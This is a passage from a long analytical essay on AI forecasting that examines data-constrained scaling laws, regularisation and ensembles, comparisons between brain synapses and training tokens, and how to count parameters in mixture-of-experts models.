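Muennighoff and colleagues also concluded that surplus parameters lose value even faster than repeated text. By their formula, a brain-size model trained on 10^14 distinct tokens would perform like one with only 32 trillion parameters. If that were right, there would be little reason to build the larger model.

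That conclusion seems to be a mistake. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) traced it to the Chinchilla constants, which the earlier team had fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the earlier team's single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99% and implied that surplus parameters lost almost none of their value.

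Lovelace and colleagues instead keep the Chinchilla formula as it is and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so each extra pass does more harm when the model is large relative to the amount of distinct text. They tested the full version by training the models that different formulas predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, the formula from Muennighoff's team gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the trained model had a loss of 2.96. The formula from Lovelace and colleagues gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the loss was 2.88.

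This supports training large models on scarce text, but it also suggests that the text can't be repeated very often. A brain-size model would have three parameters per distinct token, so by the simplest formula the penalty for each extra pass would be 60 times what it is at Chinchilla's proportions. In that formula, the penalty also stays the same when model and text grow together, while the size and data terms shrink. At brain size, a second pass would reduce the data term by only about 0.0035, and a penalty too small to notice in the experiments could cancel that gain. The models used for the fit had at most a billion parameters, 300,000 times fewer than the brain-size model, so nobody knows whether the penalty behaves this way at that scale.

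### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Developers can also change the training method so that a large model memorises less (regularisation). A common technique is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it each increase in size lowered the loss. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 as model size increases, while the best loss from the usual method was 3.75.

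Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, did better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the loss of 3.43 projected for a single infinitely large model. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gives a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, even with the best number of passes. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

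The usual method in this comparison already repeats the text, so the gain should come on top of the repetition in Epoch AI's estimate. Multiplying 3×10^14 tokens by 5.17 gives about 1.6×10^15, which happens to equal the ceiling for repetition alone. Ensembles would then remove about two thirds of the difference between the loss on the available text and the loss on 6×10^15 tokens.

It is uncertain whether the gain would persist at that scale. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to seven parameters per distinct token, more than the brain-size model's three. But their largest model was about 200,000 times smaller than the brain-size model, and their largest dataset, 1.6 billion tokens, was about 60,000 times smaller than 10^14. They argue that the gain should persist because the loss falls at nearly the same rate with all their methods, towards floors between 1.89 and 1.96. By 10^14 tokens,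 though, the usual method would be only about 0.08 above its floor. The fitted floors differ by 0.07, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the advantage would remain.

The results also weaken the case for a single brain-size model. Kim and colleagues found that two 300-million-parameter models did better than one 600-million-parameter model, the size that corresponds to three parameters per token in these experiments. The finished system doesn't have to be large either. They trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model of that size.

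All of this takes a lot of compute. Training the five 1.4-billion-parameter models for about 16 passes each used 1.3×10^20 FLOP in total, about 11,000 times what a model sized by the 20:1 rule would use on 200 million tokens. At the same proportions, 10^14 distinct tokens would require 3.5×10^15 parameters in total and 3.4×10^31 FLOP, three times the compute needed to train the central brain-size model on enough fresh text.

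Other methods add less. Strong weight decay cut Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting penalty by about 70%, but it raised the loss when the model saw its text only once. Xu and colleagues trained each model on an extra copy of its input with some tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it roughly doubled the compute per pass.

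Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, once seemed more promising. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that they get more from repeated text than models that predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage at 257 million parameters, but most of this apparent advantage came from poor settings for the ordinary model. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42.

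Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for how an infinitely large model's loss falls as the amount of distinct text increases. Extrapolated to 10^14 tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.84, less than half the minimum loss that Kim and colleagues estimated on text from the same source. Differences in how the teams split text into tokens could explain some of that gap, but probably not a factor of two. Formulas fitted to a few hundred million tokens therefore can't reliably predict the loss of a brain-size model.

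### A brain-size model on a child's worth of text

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a far more extreme version of the same idea. The model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and learn from about 100 million carefully selected words. Gwern reasons that people become generally capable from very little data.

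The proposal builds on grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. Much later in training, it sometimes switches to a general method that works on both. Gwern suspects that language models stop at something like the memorising stage. A vastly oversized network might get past it if the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, repeatedly rose to very high values and fell again. The figure of 100 trillion parameters is a loose guess, based on assuming that GPT-4-level models have about a trillion and multiplying by 100, because networks in grokking experiments are typically far larger than their tasks seem to need.

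If a brain-size model could be trained on 100 million words, the compute estimates in the forecasts would be far too high. One pass over that many words with 3×10^14 parameters takes about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took. A thousand passes would still take only 1/46,000 of the compute that the 20:1 rule gives for a model of that size.

There is little reason to expect this. The essay reports no experiments, and Gwern rates its thesis as unlikely. A brain-size model would have over two million parameters per token, far more than the seven in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Their curve for single models flattens at a high loss however large the model gets. Gwern would answer that weight decay alone probably doesn't move a network far enough, and that average loss rewards memorisation and could hide the change. The essay therefore suggests cheaper tests on problems where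 memorising fails, such as long arithmetic. A positive result would be worth taking seriously, but would fall far short of showing that a model could learn to do research from 100 million words.

### Text that models write for themselves

A developer can also have a model write more training text. Only compute limits the supply, but adding these tokens to D may not end the data shortage.

In the loss formula, D is the number of fresh samples of human writing, so text generated by a model can't be counted toward it. Each fresh sample adds some new evidence about how people write, while a model's output contains only what the model has already learned, along with its mistakes. If 5.7×10^15 generated tokens counted as data, the formula would predict the same loss for the brain-size model whether the text came from an excellent model or from GPT-3.

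Generated text can still help. Kim and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was clearly lower than the first model's and matched what they had projected for an infinitely large single model. They cite earlier work in which models got worse after training on generated text, and think the mixture prevented this. One explanation is that the new model combines what it learns itself with what the first model learned, much like a small ensemble. All the information came from the same 200 million tokens, so the method, like other forms of regularisation, gets more out of the existing text.

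Generating the text also takes about 2N operations per token, which 6ND leaves out. Generating 5.7×10^15 tokens with a brain-size model would add 3.4×10^30 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute needed to train on them. A smaller model would need less compute to generate the text, but the brain-size model would have less to learn from it.

Reinforcement learning differs from this because its feedback can come from outside the model. The model attempts a task, and a proof checker or a set of software tests marks the attempt, so the model can learn things that no human text contains. But a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, whereas training on human text provides feedback at every token. The number of tokens generated is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned. The training aims to raise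 the score, which does not necessarily lower the loss on web text.

Token counts can be misleading even when a model only imitates worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating examples of long chains of reasoning improved a model more than adding new ones. In ordinary training on text, new tokens are at least as good as repeated ones.

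Cotra's formula handles such experience better, because its data points can be attempts at a task as well as tokens of text. AlphaStar's 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft come to about 1.3×10^13 subjective seconds, an eighth of the 10^14 one-second data points that her estimates seem to assume. So a program can generate experience on nearly that scale when it has a fast simulator that scores its attempts. But training on StarCraft teaches a program very little about other work, and most work has no such simulator. For tasks where judging an attempt takes months, Cotra's long-horizon compute estimates still apply.

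## Why does the brain have so many synapses for so little experience?

By the age of 32, a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds and has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 100,000 to a million for every second of experience. Language models usually have more training tokens than parameters. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

A forecaster who bases a model's size on the brain's synapse count needs to know why the brain has more synapses relative to its experience than compute-optimal scaling would suggest. If the brain is large only because animals can't get more data, a machine with plenty of text might do the same work with far fewer parameters. But if people can learn from so little data because their brains are so large, a machine may need that size too.

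### Seconds, words, glances and bits

The interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. With the best-supported count of 1.8×10^14 synapses, that is one token for every 900,000 synapses. Chinchilla had 18 million times as much data per parameter. Counting only the 10 trillion or so synapses in the main language areas reduces the gap to a factor of a million.

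In an interview with AIhub, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, instead counted each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as a training example. With about 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and 100 trillion synapses, the brain has at least 10,000 synapses per example. Hinton said that a network for recognising handwritten digits would need about half a billion parameters to match that ratio, and that such a network works. He said this is because it very quickly stops making errors on its training images, and so stops learning before it can overfit.

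The gap nearly disappears if we count bits from the eyes. Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received over a petabyte of visual data. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, found that estimate too high, partly because LeCun assumed each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second, while measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits. Knoche's corrected total is 2.4×10^15 bits by age 12.

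| Unit of experience | Amount | Units per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens heard and read by adulthood | 2×10^8 | 0.000001 |
| Seconds of life to age 32 | 10^9 | 0.000006 |
| Eye fixations in a lifetime | 10^10 | 0.00006 |
| Tokens from all the senses by adulthood, within Patel's range | 10^11 | 0.0006 |
| Bits leaving the retina by age 12 | 2.4×10^15 | 13 |

Knoche estimates that a text token carries about 4 bits of information, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter carry about 80 bits. In bits, a 12-year-old has received only six times less data per synapse than Chinchilla did per parameter.

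As with video, the raw bit count of what we see overstates how much there is to learn, because one moment looks much like the next. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) estimates that human vision can carry 10^7 bits a second and that specifying all the brain's synapses takes 4×10^14 bits. At full capacity, the eyes would supply that much in a little over a year. If redundancy makes the useful rate 100 times lower, as the paper assumes, they would need 133 years.

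People who are blind from birth provide a better test. In a reply to Knoche, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent as sighted people. Knoche thinks the other senses together might supply about as much information as vision, in which case blindness would only halve the total. But Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading are fully intelligent, though they take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. The billions of sensory tokens therefore can't be the main source of human ability, and the low ratios in the table are closer to the truth than the last row.

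People also remember little of what they take in. Luke (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, quotes Matt Mahoney's figure of 10^9 bits for human long-term memory, which comes from Landauer's recall tests. That is one bit for every 180,000 synapses. Mahoney suggested that some of the other synapses provide redundancy and some hold perceptual skills, which recall tests don't measure. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows a factor of ten for redundancy and still gets about one usable bit per synapse, so redundancy on that scale explains only a small part of the difference.

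The scaling law can't be used to determine which unit of data is right. If we measured Chinchilla's data in passages of 1,000 tokens, it would have 0.02 data points per parameter instead of 20. The constant B in the loss formula would change to compensate, but the exponents and every predicted loss would stay the same. A ratio of data to parameters is therefore meaningful only for the system and unit used to calculate it, which makes any direct comparison with the brain doubtful.

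### Experience costs an animal more than synapses do

Knoche explains the brain's size by the different limits that animals and AI developers face. Developers have had plenty of text, so their main limit has been computation. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or by taking in more each second. Doubling the length of childhood makes an animal more likely to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly requires more energy. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data, even though this is a wasteful way to use a fixed amount of computation.

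One commenter on Cotra's 2022 update concluded that a model much smaller than the brain might match people if it had enough data. On this view, brain size is closer to an upper limit than a requirement.

The 2024 refit of the loss formula gives an idea of how much smaller the model might be. If the brain were a transformer with 1.8×10^14 parameters trained on 10^11 tokens, its loss would be 0.203 above E. The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute would have 35 billion parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the brain, and would train on 660 billion tokens.

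This result is implausible. Chinchilla's loss was only 0.156 above E, so by this calculation it should have been better than a person, but in 2022 it couldn't do most human work. Either brains don't follow the formula, or loss on text is a poor measure of what brains do. Gwern suspects the latter, since even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people can.

By the same calculation, doubling the imaginary transformer from 1.8×10^14 to 3.6×10^14 parameters would reduce its avoidable loss by only about 0.6%. This is a problem for the explanation, because it is hard to see why so many synapses would evolve for so small a benefit. If animals did evolve extra synapses to make up for limited experience, those synapses must help them much more than extra parameters help a transformer with little training text.

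Intelligent animals, including primates, whales and elephants, also tend to mature slowly and live long, as Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. This fits the idea that experience is valuable, since these species evolved to spend a long time gaining it despite the large evolutionary disadvantages, but it suggests that a large brain does not replace experience.

The strongest evidence against the scarcity explanation would be a series of models that were trained on as much useful data as they could learn from but still performed worse than people until they approached the size of a brain.

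### Large size as the source of fast learning

Jacob Cannell, who has debated AI forecasts on the forum LessWrong, draws a different lesson from the brain. In a comment on Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), he wrote that brains prove it is possible to perform better on language tasks with orders of magnitude less data. In the discussion of Cotra's update, he accepted that a smaller model could reach the same ability by training for longer. But the larger model would still learn faster from anything new, and Cannell considers this speed the most important part of intelligence for human-level AI.

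If Cannell is right, a forecaster has a reason to keep the model near brain size. The 20:1 rule would then give the wrong data requirement, because the model would be large in order to learn from less data. But Cannell doesn't conclude that developers should build at that size now. In another exchange, Cannell said that Chinchilla scaling already suggests the brain is too big for a lifetime's data, and favoured running a smaller model much faster.

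One might expect a brain with so many synapses to memorise its experiences instead of learning from them. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton described a theory that neurons fire noisily to prevent this, as dropout does by adding noise when artificial networks are trained. He stressed that nobody knows why neurons spike. The surplus of synapses in early childhood also fits the idea that the brain is large relative to its experience, because that is when experience is scarcest.

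Patel's main objection is that size can't explain enough. A larger model reduces only the size term of the loss, which at the compute-optimal split is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model could therefore let its data term grow to fill the whole gap, and would need less data by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor is 7.1 with the refit and 8.5 with the original constants, close to Patel's figure of about ten. DeepSeek's largest training set, at 33 trillion tokens, is 165,000 times the 200 million tokens a person takes in, so a factor of ten explains very little of the difference.

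Gwern replied in the discussion *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* that the Chinchilla experiments looked for the best use of compute, with one kind of network and ordinary training settings, so they set only a loose lower limit on how efficiently a network could learn from data if it were designed to. The experiments with strong regularisation and ensembles partly support Gwern, but they cut the data needed by a factor of about five and used at most seven parameters per token, while the brain has 900,000 synapses per token of language. Patel's bound shows that current methods would not produce human-like learning from size alone, and nobody has shown that another method would.

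Neuroscience only partly supports the idea that more synapses mean faster learning. *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (2018) notes that learning ability rises with brain size across species, but that a larger circuit has to adjust more synapses using limited and noisy information about its performance. Some developmental disorders involve both too many connections in the cortex and learning difficulties. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) finds that, in models of how synapses change, learning time would limit a neuron to thousands of inputs, about as many as cortical neurons have, even if space were unlimited. This limit applies to each neuron, so evolution could still enlarge the brain by adding neurons.

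Gwern also lists evidence that human intelligence depends less on brain size than one might expect. Many people manage with much smaller brains than others, and children can recover remarkably well after losing one hemisphere. But these cases involve differences of about a factor of two, and a power law would predict only a small effect from halving a network, so they provide little evidence about a model a thousand times smaller.

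A more direct test is to give a small network the same amount of experience as a person. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. This is evidence that fast learning doesn't always require a huge network. But the program failed badly at games that reward exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye against a human score of about 70,000, and nobody has shown that the method works for open-ended jobs. A small model that learned such jobs as quickly as people do would be the clearest evidence against Cannell's view.

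Transformative AI also might not need to learn quickly. Patel points out that a developer can train a model on a common office task very inefficiently and spread the cost over billions of uses. But other jobs bring new problems every day that no developer could prepare for. AI companies hope that models trained inefficiently will automate AI research and then solve the problem of slow learning themselves. In that case, the first transformative model might not learn like a person.

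### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so perhaps most of its training happened before birth. The data-to-synapse ratio would then leave out most of the data. A forecaster could no longer call the brain oversized, but would have no new reason to think a machine needs to be as large. A machine without the inherited knowledge might just need more data.

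The usual reply is that the genome is too small. Its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, so it holds less than the 3 gigabytes Patel gives. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* puts it at about 700 megabytes, which is roughly 6×10^9 bits, or one for every 30,000 synapses. Specifying each synapse individually would take nearly 70,000 times as many bits, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that people can't inherit knowledge of a particular language, because genes don't vary with the language a person speaks.

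This means the genome can't store the finished settings of the synapses, but evolution could have helped in other ways. Patel thinks it found good learning rules and goals. One of Gwern's commenters suggested that evolution supplies compact biases that start the right structures early, so the brain doesn't have to discover them from experience. Some prey animals can walk within minutes or hours of birth, though Gwern notes that they practise by twitching in the womb.

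Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that shows how a short description can give a network a useful start. Before training a language model on text, they trained it on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by randomly chosen grid rules. The model then learned up to 1.6 times faster and did better than one that started with ten times as many tokens of web text. This speedup is tiny compared with a 165,000-fold difference in data.

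Human performance depends on prior knowledge. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game, players took over 20 minutes to finish it instead of under two. The experiment can't show whether that knowledge came from the players' genes or their years of experience. Skills too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them are more informative. Patel observes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, whereas even a fully pretrained model needs examples from many experts. If that difference persists, inherited knowledge of the world can't fully explain it, though a better inherited way of learning still could.

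### A ratio measured on one kind of network

The comparison with Chinchilla may also reveal nothing about brains. DeepMind measured its ratio on transformers that processed each piece of text once. People choose what to look at, act on the world and see the results, and go over old memories. Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but rejects it, partly because the brain learns continually and the cortex is structured nothing like a transformer's layers.

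If so, a forecaster can't use the 20:1 rule to argue that the brain is 1,000 times too large, or that it should have had 1,000 times more experience. The forecaster can still use the rule to estimate how much data a transformer with 3×10^14 parameters would need, because the rule applies to transformers whatever the reason for their size. But the forecaster loses the reason for expecting that transformer to match a brain, since equal numbers of parameters and synapses need not give equal ability when the two systems learn differently.

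Gwern's observation that convolutional networks and transformers have similar scaling exponents is some evidence against such a strict separation. The evidence would be stronger if brains had similar exponents too, but even then the best ratio would depend on constants that nobody has measured in a brain. To measure them, researchers would have to vary an animal's brain size and its experience independently, as DeepMind did with N and D. Comparing species doesn't separate the two well, because larger-brained animals also tend to have longer childhoods.

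## Which parameters count when a model uses only some of them?

A dense network has a single size, N. Many of the strongest current language models are mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their size can be given as total parameters, which are all those the model stores, or active parameters, which are those it uses for any one token. The total can be more than thirty times the active count, so anyone who wants a brain-size model has to decide which count to compare with the brain.

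### How a sparse model works

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A sparse model replaces this block with many networks of the same kind, known as experts. A small learned component, the router, scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs:

y = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(x)

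Here x is the layer's input for that token, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. The sum covers only the chosen experts. Many designs add a shared expert that processes every token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a variant in which the first few layers choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity instead of by learned scores.

An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so developers usually raise the routing scores of experts that receive too few, to distribute tokens more evenly. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) warn in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that uneven routing can make a model behave as if it had fewer parameters than it stores.

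Experts that a token skips do no work in the forward or the backward pass. Training compute therefore follows the active count, N_a:

C ≈ 6 × N_a × D

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this formula with a count of the operations in each part of the network. The two were close at every level of sparsity, and closest for large models.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for a sparse and a dense model trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. The sparse model has 32.1 billion parameters, but only 3.8 billion (12%) are active for each token, because each token goes to 8 of 128 experts. The active share is higher than the 6% of experts used because every token also passes through attention and other parts that have no experts. Training the sparse model took about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, less than half the 5.4×10^23 for the dense model, which has 8.6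 billion parameters. Estimating the sparse model's compute from its total parameter count would overstate it more than eightfold.

### Which count belongs beside the synapses?

The total parameter count is the closer match to a synapse count because both measure how many connections a system stores. Sparse models also resemble brains in how often they use each connection. A model that processes four words a second and uses 1 in 32 of its parameters on each token uses each parameter about 0.17 times a second on average, which is within Carlsmith's range for how often a synapse receives a signal. A dense model at the same speed uses every parameter about five times a second.

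Active parameters determine how much computation a model performs, and the neural network anchors start from that amount. Cotra mentioned in one sentence that some models use only a small fraction of their parameters in each pass, and named GShard, a mixture-of-experts model from 2020. But she took her range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass from ordinary dense designs. A model that uses one parameter in 32 performs about 0.06 FLOP per parameter per pass, well below her range.

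Her method therefore gives two very different sizes for a sparse model. If we keep her 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and assume five tokens a second, the model has 10^15 active parameters and, with one parameter in 32 active, 3.2×10^16 in total. That is over thirty times the highest usual estimate of the brain's synapses. If we keep her 3×10^14 parameters as the total, the model has about 9×10^12 active parameters and uses about 10^14 FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her estimate for the brain. The same choice exists for a dense model, but the two sizes differ only by a factor of three.

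Her argument is about computation, so the active parameter count fits it better than the total. But the active count doesn't fully determine what a model costs to run, because the hardware has to keep all the experts in memory and read many of them when it serves many users. Epoch AI expects a sparse model to cost less to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more than a dense model with the same active count.

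Whether total or active parameters matter more for ability seems to depend on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* reports that extra total parameters improve memorisation, but that among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reason more accurately. Abnar and colleagues similarly found that dense models beat sparse ones with the same loss at reading comprehension. Writing out longer chains of reasoning may narrow the gap. When Abnar and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, a sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than they would have expected from dense models with the same number of active parameters, but they tested only one sparse model.

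### Scaling laws for sparse models

Abnar and colleagues trained models at five compute budgets between 3×10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, varying the sparsity (the share of experts each token skips) from 0 to 98%. At each budget, greater sparsity increased the best total parameter count, reduced the best active parameter count and lowered the loss. The additional experts gave the model more capacity with almost no extra computation, and the smaller active count left compute for training on more tokens.

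They summarised the results in a formula:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/[(1−S)^δ N^γ]

N is the total number of parameters and S is the share of experts that each token skips. The fitted λ is negative, so the fourth term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fitted δ and γ are both about 0.160, so the last term depends on (1−S)N, which is roughly the number of active parameters.

The next table uses their constants to find the best model for 10^20 FLOP, treating 1−S as the active share of parameters.

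| | Dense | One in 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.64 billion | 0.35 billion |
| Total parameters | 0.64 billion | 11 billion |
| Training tokens | 26 billion | 47 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 41 | 134 |
| Loss | 2.59 | 2.29 |

By the same formula, a dense model would need about eight times the compute but only a third more text to match the sparse model's loss. Sparsity therefore helps much more with a shortage of chips than with a shortage of data.

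Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, reached similar conclusions from over 300 models. At a budget of 10^20 FLOP, their best sparse model with about 8% of experts active had a ratio of training tokens to computation per token 2.4 times that of their best dense model. The formula from Abnar and colleagues gives 2.8 for the same share of experts. Tian and colleagues also tested their results on a larger model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute. It therefore performed like a dense model with about seven times its active parameters but about a third of its total parameters.

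*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) favours less extreme sparsity. It finds that the loss is lowest with 40% of parameters active in a model with 30 billion in total, and 22% in one with 671 billion. It acknowledges that gains become marginal as the active share approaches this optimum, so developers have reason to choose a smaller share. Much of the disagreement between studies arises because this one fixes the total size and lets training compute rise with the active share, whereas Abnar and colleagues fix the compute and let the total size grow.

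Using models with up to 79 billion total parameters, Sarkar and colleagues confirmed the trends Abnar and colleagues had found. For a fixed number of FLOP, the best model was always the sparsest they had data for, with about 98% of its parameters inactive. But on real hardware, sparse models waste time moving tokens between chips. They estimated that on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. When they fixed the hardware and training time instead of the number of FLOP, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss.

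It is unclear whether extra experts keep helping as models grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks, but measured against active parameters, and finds that adding experts mainly changes the constants. If that is right, a sparse model has an initial advantage over a dense one with the same number of active parameters, but further gains depend on more active parameters and data.

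### A sparse model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses

An informal estimate from an online discussion shows how much sparsity could change the compute requirement. It starts from 250 trillion total parameters, the midpoint of a 200 to 300 trillion range for the brain's synapses. If one parameter in 32 is active, the model uses about 8 trillion at a time.

The estimate uses 350 tokens per active parameter, rounded from 40 × 6 × 1.5 = 360. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 implied the ratio of 40 for a dense model at 4×10^25 FLOP. The factor of six adjusts for sparsity and is read from the charts of Abnar and colleagues. The factor of 1.5 adjusts for greater compute, because the Llama 3 experiments suggested that the best ratio rises by about that much for each thousandfold increase. With 7.8×10^12 active parameters, the model needs 2.7×10^15 tokens, and training takes 6 × 7.8×10^12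 × 2.7×10^15, or about 1.3×10^29 FLOP. (The estimate gives 2×10^29, somewhat more than its inputs imply.) A dense model with 250 trillion parameters would need 7.5×10^30 FLOP by the 20:1 rule, nearly 60 times the 1.3×10^29 calculated here.

Each input is uncertain. The fitted formula gives a sparsity factor of 3.3 at 10^20 FLOP, not six. The refit of the Chinchilla data suggests a dense ratio nearer 20 than 40, and doesn't establish that the ratio rises with compute. The active share may also be too low, since some parts of a sparse model process every token. In Tian and colleagues' 17.5-billion-parameter model, each token used 3.1% of the experts but 4.9% of the parameters.

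| Version of the estimate | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 350 | 2.7×10^15 | 1.3×10^29 |
| Sparsity factor of 3.3 | 198 | 1.5×10^15 | 7.3×10^28 |
| Sparsity factor of 3.3, dense ratio fixed at 20 | 66 | 5.2×10^14 | 2.4×10^28 |
| 4.9% of parameters active | 350 | 4.2×10^15 | 3.1×10^29 |
| Dense model, 20:1 rule | 20 | 5×10^15 | 7.5×10^30 |

All the sparse versions need far less compute than the dense model, mostly because each token passes through few of the parameters. The saving in data is much smaller. As stated, the estimate implies about 11 tokens per total parameter, close to the 12 that the refit gives for a dense brain-size model. The total number of tokens is nine times Epoch AI's central estimate of usable public text.

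The sparsity factor is the weakest input, because the experiments behind it stopped at 10^21 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude short of 10^29. The published formulas are unreliable when extrapolated that far. At 10^29 FLOP, the formula from Abnar and colleagues recommends about 8×10^14 active parameters and only 2×10^13 tokens for both dense and sparse models, so the sparsity factor disappears. The fits by Tian and colleagues instead imply that the factor grows from 2.4 to about nine.

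Even with the right inputs, the comparison with a dense model would be misleading, because sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters differ in ability. If transformative AI needs the equivalent of a dense model with 3×10^14 parameters, a sparse model with the proportions that Tian and colleagues tested would need about 8.6×10^14 total and 4.2×10^13 active parameters to match it. Training it on the same 6×10^15 tokens would take 1.5×10^30 FLOP, a seventh of the dense requirement rather than a sixtieth. The saving could be larger, since Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models grows with compute.

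A forecaster who matches the brain's computation instead of its storage gets no reduction in estimated training compute. With 10^15 active parameters and 350 tokens for each, training takes 2×10^33 FLOP. Whether the forecaster matches total or active parameters therefore changes the estimate by about four orders of magnitude, more than any of the corrections in the table.

### Brain-scale storage in 2022

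By 2022, researchers in China had a system that could train a sparse model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) describes the system, which ran on a Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. It could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10^18 operations a second, and had the capacity to train one with 174 trillion. The best-supported count of the brain's synapses is 180 trillion (1.8×10^14). The South China Morning Post reported that the supercomputer had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain".

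The parameter count didn't justify that description. The achievement was fitting so many parameters on one machine and updating them efficiently, which didn't produce human-level ability. A network has all its parameters before it has learned anything. If the 174-trillion-parameter model had the same active share and tokens per active parameter as the informal estimate, training it would take about 6×10^28 FLOP, or nearly 2,000 years at 10^18 operations a second.

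BaGuaLu is therefore strong evidence against treating total parameters as a measure of ability, but it is not much evidence about what a model of that size could do after enough training. Its successor suggests a more modest use for large machines, which is training smaller models faster. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports training at twice the first system's speed, about 2×10^18 operations a second on 12,288 GPUs. Its model has 423 billion total parameters, about 1/400 as many as the largest model the first system could hold, and 30 billion of them are active.

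## How large are the strongest models of 2026, and what do they show about either assumption?

The best open-weight model of late 2026 (one whose parameters anyone can download) is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Cotra's brain-size model has. According to 问舟's report for a Chinese technology news site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), Moonshot AI made the model from Kimi K3 by further reinforcement learning, and it uses about 104 billion parameters per token.

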